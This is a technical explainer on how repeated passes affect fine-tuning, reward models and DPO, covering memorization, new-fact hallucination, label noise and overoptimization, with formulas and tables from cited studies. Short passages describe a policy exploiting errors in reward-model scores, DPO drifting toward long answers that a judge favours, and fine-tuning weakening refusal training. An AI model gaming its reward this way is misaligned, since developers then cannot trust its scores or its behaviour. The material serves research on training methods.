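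The main experiment can't show whether repetition does more good than harm, because the base model had little room to improve. Sheikh therefore added a second task, multiplying two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The base model solved 0.2% of these problems. After the same 140 updates, the once-trained model solved 66.3%, the fresh-solution model 58.1% and the drilled model 37.9%. Repetition lost by a wide margin here, although it won at equal numbers of updates in the grid experiment. Unlike that experiment, this one measured a task score and used worked solutions averaging about 870 tokens. The result fits Fauber's finding that a new skill needs a large set of examples. Later training damaged all three models' performance on this task, and after the instruction stress test each solved fewer than 1% of the problems.

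### Facts the model didn't know

Training answers often contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) studied how learning such facts affects a model's other knowledge. Before fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2-S, the researchers asked it questions such as "Where is Paris located?" many times each, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on new questions. They used the test score as a stand-in for hallucination, since the model could answer only from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

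The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on development questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the data barely changed accuracy at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned all the examples, and its accuracy had fallen, with larger drops when the data contained more unknown facts. The table shows accuracy for models trained on one kind of fact or on a natural mix.

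| Training facts | All test questions, best pass | All test questions, 50 passes | Facts the model reliably knew, best pass | Facts the model reliably knew, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only facts it always got right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Only facts it sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Only unknown facts | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

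After 50 passes over unknown facts alone, the model got nearly half of the facts wrong that it had previously known well. Most real datasets are closer to the natural mix, which lost only 1.7 points overall. Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a straight-line formula to the scores after each pass:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half of a dataset is unknown, learning all of that half costs about four points.

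The damage can start much earlier. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model's accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93% within the first one or two passes, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96% however long training continued. So the extra passes did no harm on their own, and a number of passes that is safe for PaLM 2-S isn't necessarily safe for another model.

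Kaplan and colleagues then asked why new facts displace old ones. They invented up to a million places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers. The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million combined names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. Both kinds should have done similar harm if the model were running out of room for facts or had simply learned to answer when it didn't know.

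Their explanation treats the model's factual knowledge as a memory that links a representation of each subject, called its key, to an answer. To a first approximation, one update on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the score of a possible answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the two keys, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output directions for the answers, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the keys overlap. If Bergadena's key resembles Milan's, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece. In a test with four degrees of overlap and 10,000 facts each, forgetting rose with the overlap, from 2.1 to 10.3 points.

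Researchers cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. This could happen without changing many of the model's answers, as long as it was confident enough in its old ones.

### Private text, copyrighted text and refusals

A model that memorizes customer records or medical notes from its fine-tuning set may reveal them to a stranger. Memorization began early in Slack and Al Moubayed's runs, so the stopping point matters, and they compared the two usual ways of choosing it. Models chosen by task score had memorized less than models chosen by validation loss, which suggests that the task score peaked before validation loss reached its minimum. For InstructGPT the order was reversed, so choosing by task score won't always limit memorization.

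Fine-tuning can also bring back copyrighted text that a model memorized in pretraining, as Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Qi and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning data can undo some of that training. This finding doesn't show how much worse the tenth pass is than the first. But Baseten's models lost general instruction-following with extra passes, and refusals might weaken similarly, so it makes sense to repeat safety tests whenever the number of passes changes.

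### Remedies and what they cost

Replay, which mixes some earlier data into later training, is the most direct way to protect a fragile model. Sheikh replaced 2 of the 32 examples in each batch with the model's own reasoning solutions during 60 updates of instruction tuning at the original learning rate. The drilled model then lost 1.1 points more than the once-trained model, compared with 13.1 without replay. Replay takes about 7% more examples, but it requires the original solutions, which people who adapt a released model often don't have. Sheikh didn't try replay in the harsher stages.

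Kotha and Liang couldn't get the original training data for Llama 3, so they fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models while replaying public instruction data or web text similar to what the models had probably trained on. Accuracy rose by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by up to 2% on questions in Basque. If a fraction $\rho$ of the training steps goes to replay, the run needs $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, so spending half the steps on replay doubles the length of the run. These gains are on the trained tasks, so we can't tell from them how well replay protects the model's other abilities.

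Sampling fresh solutions prevented the damage in all of Sheikh's mathematics tests, but it requires about eight correct solutions to each problem. On the base-7 task, it also taught the model less than a single pass over more problems did. A developer who notices the damage can repair the model with less work, using 160 examples of reasoning training.

The simplest remedy for new facts is to remove them from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues found that models trained without the unknown examples lost very little accuracy between the best pass and the fiftieth. But finding those examples took 170 answers to each question (ten prompts, each with one most-probable answer and 16 samples). Removal also doesn't help a developer who wants the model to learn the facts.

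Kaplan and colleagues also tested self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and then continued training with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. The drop in accuracy on known facts shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. This method requires running the frozen copy alongside the model during training. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, protected old knowledge about as well, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. LoRA and penalties on changes to the weights helped much less than self-distillation.

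They also tried both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction-tuning set. The table gives the share of AlpacaEval answers that a judge model preferred at the fourth pass and the accuracy on known facts at the end of training.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
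| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Self-distillation resembles the penalty that stopped Shi and colleagues' model from learning to answer as an assistant. That penalty held the model close to the base model, which had never learned to answer that way. Kaplan and colleagues hold theirs close to a frozen copy that has already had a pass of fine-tuning, which probably explains why the penalty didn't interfere with learning.

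To limit memorization, Slack and Al Moubayed monitored an early warning sign, the short sequences that a model's output shares with its training text, and stopped training when the average score for this overlap passed 20 out of 100. Stopping there lost little performance, though the threshold may need adjusting for other datasets. They also tried adding a penalty based on such sequences to the loss, which cut memorization by up to 40%.

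## Why are reward models usually trained for one pass?

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's supervised models for 16 passes despite a rising validation loss, because people kept preferring the outputs from later passes, but it trained the reward model for only one pass over the human rankings. A reward model produces scores rather than text, so people can't judge it by which outputs they prefer. Its validation loss measures how well differences between scores predict held-out human choices, which makes a rising loss harder to dismiss. Most developers have stopped after one pass, though a few have made two, three or five without much harm.

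### One label for two long texts

To make a reward model, developers take a language model, remove the final layer that produces next-token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}},$$

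where $r_\theta$ is the score. The difference between the two scores is called the margin, and $\sigma$ turns it into the probability that the model gives to the human's choice. (DPO puts a score derived from the language model's own probabilities into the same formula.) A margin of zero is a coin toss and costs 0.69. A margin of 3 in favor of the preferred response costs 0.05, and a margin of 5 costs 0.007. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training on a pair always pushes its two scores further apart, even when the model already has them in the right order.

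A supervised example with a 38-token answer provides 38 targets, and a model has to get many of them right to fit the example. A preference pair provides only one, so the model can fit it by associating a single detail of the two texts, such as an odd phrase or a rare name, with "better" or "worse". Two responses of a few hundred words contain plenty of such details. The rankings that OpenAI's contractors made for 33,207 prompts would fit in a file of less than 100 kilobytes, not counting the texts, and the reward model trained on them had 6 billion parameters.

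### Labels that are right 73% of the time

Memorizing the labels would do little harm if they were always right. Suppose instead that one response in each pair really is better, and that the label picks it 73% of the time. This is close to the 72.4% accuracy with which OpenAI's reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had trained on. If a model gives the better response a margin of $m$ on every held-out pair, its average loss is

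$$-0.73 \log \sigma(m) - 0.27 \log \sigma(-m).$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.73$, which means a margin of $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1.0.

| Margin for the better response | Loss if the label is right | Loss if the label is wrong | Average loss | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.58 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.67 | 73% |
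| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.86 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 1.36 | 73% |

A model that gives every held-out pair a margin of 3 therefore has a worse loss than one that guesses, even though it always picks the better response. The loss becomes worse than guessing once the margin exceeds about 2.2. Agreement with the labels doesn't change as the margin grows, so a developer who tracks loss and one who tracks accuracy could disagree about whether the same run has overfit.

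The same numbers show why the first pass is safer than the second. Each update pushes a pair's margin toward its label with strength $1 - \sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the current margin in the label's favor. When the model favors the better response by a margin of 1, a correct label pushes the margin up with strength 0.27 and a wrong label pushes it down with strength 0.73. Correct labels are 2.7 times as common, so on fresh pairs the pushes cancel and the margin stays about where it should be.

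The pushes from correct and wrong labels cancel only while the model can't distinguish the two. Once it can recognize individual pairs, each pair's margin can follow its own label. The model then fits the correct labels more confidently and starts to fit the wrong ones, which at first push 2.7 times as hard as the correct ones. Held-out pairs pass through the same weights, so their margins tend to grow too.

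Whether inflated margins matter depends on how the scores are used. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, the model maximizes the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. If all the margins triple, the penalty counts for a third as much relative to the score, and the model is freer to exploit errors in the scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, which doesn't change the margins. An earlier OpenAI team rescaled its scores to a fixed variance, which would undo a uniform inflation.

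Memorized labels can also change the order in which the model ranks responses, and rescaling can't repair that. Suppose the held-out margins still average 1 but vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The model then ranks the worse response higher in about 16% of pairs, and its agreement with the labels falls from 73% to about 66%.

### OpenAI's single pass

In the earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles and Reddit posts. Their labelers picked the best of four responses, and the loss was the four-way version of the pairwise loss. They trained the reward model for one pass "to avoid overfitting to the small amount of human data" and reported no runs with more passes.

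One pass was enough for the simpler style tasks. The reward models got only 625 updates, from 5,000 comparisons in batches of eight, yet people preferred the resulting continuations to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time. The labels were also very noisy. When two labelers chose from the same four responses, they agreed 38% of the time on the most positive continuation and 46% of the time on the best Reddit summary, compared with 25% by chance.

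Ziegler and colleagues also had trouble with multiple passes when they tried to use one network as both the reward model and the model that writes the responses, hoping that the two jobs would help each other. They had at most 60,000 human labels, against 2 million sampled responses for reinforcement learning. They couldn't keep the shared network good at both jobs without making many passes over the labels and overfitting. After several attempts they went back to separate networks. This result comes from a shared network with a 33-to-1 data imbalance, so it doesn't show how a separate reward model would have done on a second pass.

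InstructGPT provides more direct evidence. Ouyang and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter reward model on batches of 64 prompts, so one pass took about 520 updates. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but training for more than one pass clearly worsened the validation loss. They don't report by how much, or what happened to accuracy. Going by the table above, the loss could have risen a good deal while the model still ranked responses just as well.

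### Repetition inside a single pass

OpenAI's data collection provides better evidence that memorization also damages the ranking. The labelers ranked several responses at once to save time, so the same response appears in several pairs. In a ranking of $K$ responses, each response belongs to $K - 1$ pairs. A ranking of nine therefore produces 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them.

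At first, the team shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, and the reward model overfit within a single pass. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. The team's explanation is that each pair could bring a separate update, so the model could train on the same response eight times in one pass. The pairs also carry less information than their number suggests, because the eight comparisons between neighbors in the ranking determine the other 28.

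The remedy was to put all the pairs for a prompt into the same update. The loss for one prompt becomes the average over its pairs,

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big),$$

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking, with $y_w$ the response the labeler ranked higher. The model now scores each response once, and all of its wins and losses count together. A response ranked fifth of nine, for example, beats four others and loses to four. If all the scores start out equal, these eight pushes cancel in the grouped update. With shuffled pairs, they arrive as eight separate steps on the same text, and each step gives the model another chance to learn its particular wording.

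Grouping also saves computation, since the model scores nine responses instead of both sides of 36 pairs. More importantly here, it greatly improved validation accuracy as well as validation loss. Overconfidence alone can't lower accuracy, so the shuffled run must have put more held-out pairs in the wrong order. This comparison is the closest thing in the InstructGPT work to a controlled test of repetition, although grouping also changed what each batch contained.

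It also means that "one epoch" can understate how often a reward model trains on each response. If a developer cuts rankings into pairs, shuffles them and trains for one epoch, the model may train on each response eight times, half as often as OpenAI's supervised models trained on each demonstration in their 16 passes.

### Cohere's collapse and two-stage training

The strongest warning against a second pass is in Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on a 111-billion-parameter language model for businesses. It describes reward models as prone to memorization, "causing catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data". It gives no figures for the collapse and doesn't specify the size of the reward models, the number of training pairs in those runs or whether "performance" means loss or accuracy. But a developer is unlikely to call a moderate rise in loss a catastrophic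 collapse, so the damage probably went beyond inflated margins.

To make its best data count for more without repeating it, Cohere trained in two stages on different data. For the first stage, it used a group of reward models to relabel about 4 million comparisons that it considered lower in quality. It made one pass over them in batches of 1,024, with a learning rate that peaked at 4 × 10⁻⁵. The second stage used about 350,000 high-quality comparisons in batches of 16, with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Cohere gives the number of passes only for the first stage.

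The second stage's learning rate is 13 times lower, but each comparison shares its update with far fewer others. Peak learning rate divided by batch size roughly measures how much one comparison can move the model, and by that measure a second-stage comparison counts about five times as much as a first-stage one. The good data also comes last, so no later training can overwrite it. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer might get a similar effect by training on the good examples several times.

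The labels were soft, meaning that a label could be any probability between 0 and 1. If the label says that the first response is better with probability $q$, the loss for a margin $m$ in its favor is

$$-q \log \sigma(m) - (1 - q) \log \sigma(-m),$$

and the lowest loss comes at $m = \log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. With a label of 0.73, the best margin is about 1, and training pulls the scores back together if they move further apart. A model that memorized this label perfectly would end up with the right amount of confidence, whereas an ordinary label would keep pushing the margin up forever.

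Cohere took some of its second-stage labels from the strength of people's preferences and some from a group of models. Where the models' labels contradicted the human annotations, it moved the comparisons to the first stage. It labeled its gold-standard comparisons 0.999, or 0.5 for ties. A label of 0.999 still allows a margin of 6.9, so soft labels restrain the model only where they indicate uncertainty. That uncertainty also has to be accurate. If a group of reward models share a mistake, such as favoring long answers, averaging their judgments will produce confident labels that repeat it.

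The finished reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses. This shows that the recipe works as a whole, but Cohere didn't publish results with and without each part, so we don't know how much the soft labels contributed or whether they would have made a second pass safe.

### Reward models that took more passes

The main evidence on the other side comes from two papers by a group centered at the University of Texas at Austin. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied why reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models write longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three sets of comparisons: 18,000 human judgments of answers to general questions, 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange ranked by upvotes, and 40,000 pairs of dialogue responses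 in which a model had written the worse response on purpose.

Singhal and colleagues knew the advice to stop after one pass, but they trained until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, which usually took one or two passes. They also altered the data to keep the models from favoring long answers, for example by balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected responses, removing pairs that were easy for a first reward model, and adding mismatched pairs. Training took longer on some of these altered versions, plausibly because removing an easy clue makes the task harder to learn, though they don't say which changes slowed training.

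Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models for five passes to study how the scores changed, and report that held-out accuracy had not fallen significantly by the end. This may not contradict Cohere's finding, because the models hadn't memorized much. Averaged over the second to fifth passes, most training pairs' margins were close to zero. Where a model was confidently wrong about a training pair, it had nearly always favored the longer response. A model that had memorized its labels would have corrected such errors on the later passes. So the result is good evidence that five passes don't always cause memorization, but it is little evidence on whether memorization is harmless.

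*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024), which collects new human comparisons as the language model changes, also used more than one pass. Its initial reward models trained on only 1,600 pairs for up to five passes, with the stopping point tuned on held-out data. The paper reports that the models it used usually trained for one to three passes.

At four pairs per update, one pass over 1,600 pairs is only 400 updates, so a second pass may simply have given the models enough training to learn the task. Four of the five tasks were also artificial, with labels computed by a formula. In one, the response with more distinct nouns was labeled better. These labels are never wrong, so training on them again only reinforces correct preferences.

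### Why the studies differ

| Study | Comparisons | Reward model's parameters | Updates per pass | Passes used | Effect of more passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 5,000 for style, up to 60,000 for summaries | 774 million | 625 and 1,875 | 1 | Not reported |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | 6 billion | About 520 | 1 | Validation loss clearly worse |
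| Cohere | 4 million, then 350,000 | Not stated | Not stated | 1 in the first stage | Collapse on the second pass |
| Singhal and colleagues (2023) | 18,000 to 100,000 pairs | 7 billion | 4,500 to 25,000 | Usually 1 or 2 | Accuracy about the same after 5 |
| Singhal and colleagues (2024) | 1,600 pairs to begin with | 125 million to 7 billion | 400 | Usually 1 to 3 | Chosen on held-out data |

The amount of training doesn't explain the disagreement. By this count, the 2023 models made at least eight times as many updates per pass as InstructGPT's reward model, at nearly the same learning rate (10⁻⁵ against 9 × 10⁻⁶), and still tolerated more passes. Each of their updates used four pairs, while an InstructGPT batch could contain up to 2,304.

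Part of the explanation is probably that Ouyang and colleagues judged extra passes by validation loss, while Singhal and colleagues judged them by accuracy. As the arithmetic above shows, a model's loss can get much worse while its accuracy stays the same. Accuracy is the better guide if a reward model will only pick the best of several responses or filter data, because only the order of the scores matters. If a language model will train against the scores, their size matters too. But the difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, since most of the 2023 margins stayed near zero, so overconfidence can't have raised the loss much.

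The difference might also come from how much of the network the researchers trained. Singhal and colleagues used LoRA, and a model with fewer trainable weights may be less able to memorize tens of thousands of arbitrary labels. However, the 2024 paper reports that LoRA made no difference to the reward models in initial experiments, and in supervised fine-tuning the staircase-shaped loss curve of memorization has appeared both with and without LoRA.

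The effect of model size is harder to judge because none of these studies varied size and number of passes together. Ouyang and colleagues found that 175-billion-parameter reward models could reach a lower validation loss than the 6-billion-parameter one but trained less stably. Singhal and colleagues got only slightly better accuracy from a 13-billion-parameter model than from a 7-billion-parameter one. Larger models therefore have a modest advantage in one or two passes, but it is an open question whether they also memorize labels sooner.

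Label noise has the clearest theoretical effect. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and each labeler made independent mistakes, about 84% of individual labels would be right. The best margin would then be about 1.7, and the margin could pass 4 before the loss was worse than guessing. If only 60% of labels are right, the best margin is 0.4 and the loss is worse than guessing from about 0.8. Real datasets mix obvious choices with near-ties, and a second pass should do the most harm on the near-ties. Singhal and colleagues' reward model reached an accuracy of only 61.5% on noisy human judgments of question answering, against 80% on the dialogue pairs.

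Learning rate is the easiest factor for a developer to test. InstructGPT's results barely changed with the learning rate, but Ouyang and colleagues varied it by at most 50% and don't describe runs that combined a much lower rate with several passes. In supervised fine-tuning, a long run at a high constant rate did far more damage than one whose rate decayed. The same may be true of reward models, in which case part of the harm from a second pass would come from steps that are too large on pairs the model has already fitted.

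All five studies trained reward models that output a score. Other reward models write out a judgment before giving a verdict. When developers train these models on written judgments, each target is many tokens long, and memorizing one label would be a much smaller part of fitting it, so the one-pass rule may not apply. But if the training rewards only the final verdict, each pair again provides one noisy bit, and the calculation about wrong labels still applies.

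## When does direct preference optimization overfit?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not always share the one-pass limit of reward models, although it fits the same preference pairs with the same pairwise loss. Whatever DPO fits, including noise, changes the model's answers directly. In some experiments the answers stop improving or get worse during the first pass, before any pair has repeated. In others they keep improving for three passes.

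### Where the loss comes from

DPO starts from the goal of reinforcement learning with a reward model, which is to raise the reward without drifting too far from a starting point. That starting point is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training (usually the product of supervised fine-tuning). If $r(x, y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the trained model $\pi_\theta$ should maximize

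$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution,

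$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$.

DPO uses this equation backwards. It treats $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score a reward model would have given, and puts that score into the reward model's loss. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

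$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma(\beta g), \qquad g = d(y_w) - d(y_l), \qquad d(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $d(y)$ is how much training has changed the log-probability of response $y$. The gap $g$ measures how far training has moved the model, relative to the reference model, toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The margin is $\beta g$.

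### Why the margin keeps growing

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta g)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The factor in front, $\beta(1 - \sigma(\beta g))$, is the strength of the push, as for a reward model but multiplied by $\beta$, and it depends only on the gap $g$. When training begins, the model and the reference are identical, so the gap is zero and every pair gets the same push, $\beta/2$, regardless of how well the reference already ranked it. As the gap grows, the push fades without reaching zero, as with a reward model, but here $\beta$ sets how quickly.

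| Gap $g$ | Push with $\beta = 0.1$ | Push with $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.0000002 |

Once the gap reaches 10, a pair has almost no effect on training with $\beta = 0.5$, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it still has more than half its original effect.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, work out where the pushing would end. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$, then under the standard model of preferences the best possible solution satisfies

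$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.73$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one rise by a factor of about 7. With $\beta = 0.1$ they rise by a factor of about 21,000, though this is only about 13% per token over an 80-token answer. But most datasets have one label per pair, which is equivalent to $\alpha = 1$ and makes the optimal ratio infinite. If a model can tell individual pairs apart, it can therefore keep reducing its training loss by widening the gap between the two responses without limit.

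The same paper shows that a falling loss is weak evidence that the model now ranks the better answer higher. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 30 higher than the preferred one, as it would if the preferred answer had 15 extra tokens with a log-probability of −2 each. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model ranks the preferred answer higher only once the loss on that pair is below 0.05. So the average loss can fall a long way while the model still ranks such pairs wrongly.

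### How the preferred answer can become less likely

The loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, and a model can widen this difference while lowering both. A simple example is a bag-of-words model, which picks each word independently of the others. Suppose its vocabulary is "very" and "good", and its answers are two words long. The preferred answer is "very good" and the rejected one is "very very". The reference model gives each word a probability of one half.

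| | Reference | Later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "very" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| "very good" (preferred) | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| "very very" (rejected) | 25% | 1% | 0.01% |
| "good good" (in no pair) | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| Gap $g$ | 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Loss with $\beta = 1$ | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The word "very" appears once in the preferred answer and twice in the rejected one, so making it less likely lowers the rejected answer's probability more. The gap between their log-probabilities can grow without limit, and the loss keeps falling, even as the preferred answer's probability drops to nearly zero. Almost all the probability ends up on "good good", an answer that was not in any comparison.

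A real language model chooses each word based on the ones before it, so it could in principle make "good" more likely after "very" without changing anything else. But two answers to the same prompt usually share much of their wording, and the same weights compute both, so training on one can affect the other. Chen and colleagues cite several groups that saw DPO lower the likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers, and they infer that the probability must be going to text outside the data, some of it possibly undesirable. If so, the labels can't steer the model away from that text, because no pair covers it.

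### Within the first pass

The best-documented drift beyond the data is in answer length. Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B for two passes on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, a public set of human comparisons, with $\beta = 0.1$. They periodically measured the model's win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate peaked within the first tenth of the first pass, when the answers were already almost twice as long as the supervised model's. Length and KL divergence kept rising for the rest of the run, but the win rate never improved.

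The training data hardly explains the doubling. Preferred answers in HH average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own answers. On answers written by the trained model, length accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward. The model had learned a reward that was reasonable on the training pairs but badly wrong on the longer answers it then began to write.

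GPT-4, the judge, tends to favor long answers, so part of the quick rise to that early peak probably came from length alone. In that case, the peak after a tenth of a pass doesn't mark the model's best quality. The model first learned the easiest way to score well and then, as Park and colleagues suggest, failed to learn subtler features of the preferences.

A second experiment on the same model and dataset gave a similar result. Chen and colleagues compared the trained model with the reference at checkpoints within a single pass, using 500 responses and a GPT-4 judge. At first, the win rate and the share of pairs ranked correctly both rose. Later the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy and test loss were still improving. A developer watching only the validation loss would have seen no overfitting and kept training. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margin too hard, once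 the model is far from its reference, damages the general writing ability it acquired in pretraining.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024), a group that overlaps with Park's, found related early peaks in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Across a wide range of allowed drift, DPO and similar methods often deteriorated before finishing one pass over the data. Repeated examples can't be the cause, so the usual advice to make a single pass doesn't prevent it.

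### Over several passes

Chen and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B and GPT-2 for five passes, using three random seeds for each. In most runs the validation loss was lowest at the end of the first pass. They tracked 1,000 training pairs, sorting them by whether the reference model ranked them correctly and whether the model being trained did. Margins widened steadily, mostly on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. When the validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs were now ranked correctly. The ranking improved substantially only much later, well after the validation loss had started to rise, as one would expect if the model was by then learning pairs individually.

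A longer text usually has a lower total probability, and preferred answers tend to be longer, so some pairs count as wrong only because of length. Before any preference training, Pythia-2.8B ranked 46.4% of HH test pairs correctly, and 51.0% after an adjustment for length, both close to chance. The paper doesn't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and the experiment is better evidence of where the training effort goes than of how good the model is.

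Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent multi-pass evidence in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ on models of 7 billion parameters and up, including the supervised version of Zephyr-7B. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored answers from several language models. After every pass, a Llama 3 model judged the trained model's answers against the starting model's on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. For every starting model, the win rate rose during the first few passes and then dropped significantly.

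The usual counterexample is *Zephyr* (2023), in which Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model with DPO on UltraFeedback. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy on its training pairs after one pass. Despite this apparent overfitting, its scores on chat benchmarks kept improving, and the best model had made three passes. "Accuracy" here means that the gap $g$ had become positive on nearly every training pair, not that the model had learned to rank the answers correctly. When Chen and colleagues tested the finished model on all four UltraFeedback answers to each prompt, it put them in the right order 1.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the supervised version.

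The Zephyr result and the later decline don't necessarily conflict, even though the data and one of the starting models were nearly the same. Tunstall and colleagues stopped after three passes, when answer quality may still have been rising. The improvement after training accuracy reached its ceiling shows that a model can fit every label and still write better answers for a while, much as InstructGPT's supervised models did.

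In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to avoid a topic named in its instructions and talk about an alternative. For example, a helper for applicants to British universities should not bring up American ones. They generated 162,000 conversations in which the chatbot's last reply mentioned the forbidden topic, then had a model criticize and rewrite that reply. They used the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one, and trained versions of Llama 2 with $\beta = 0.5$.

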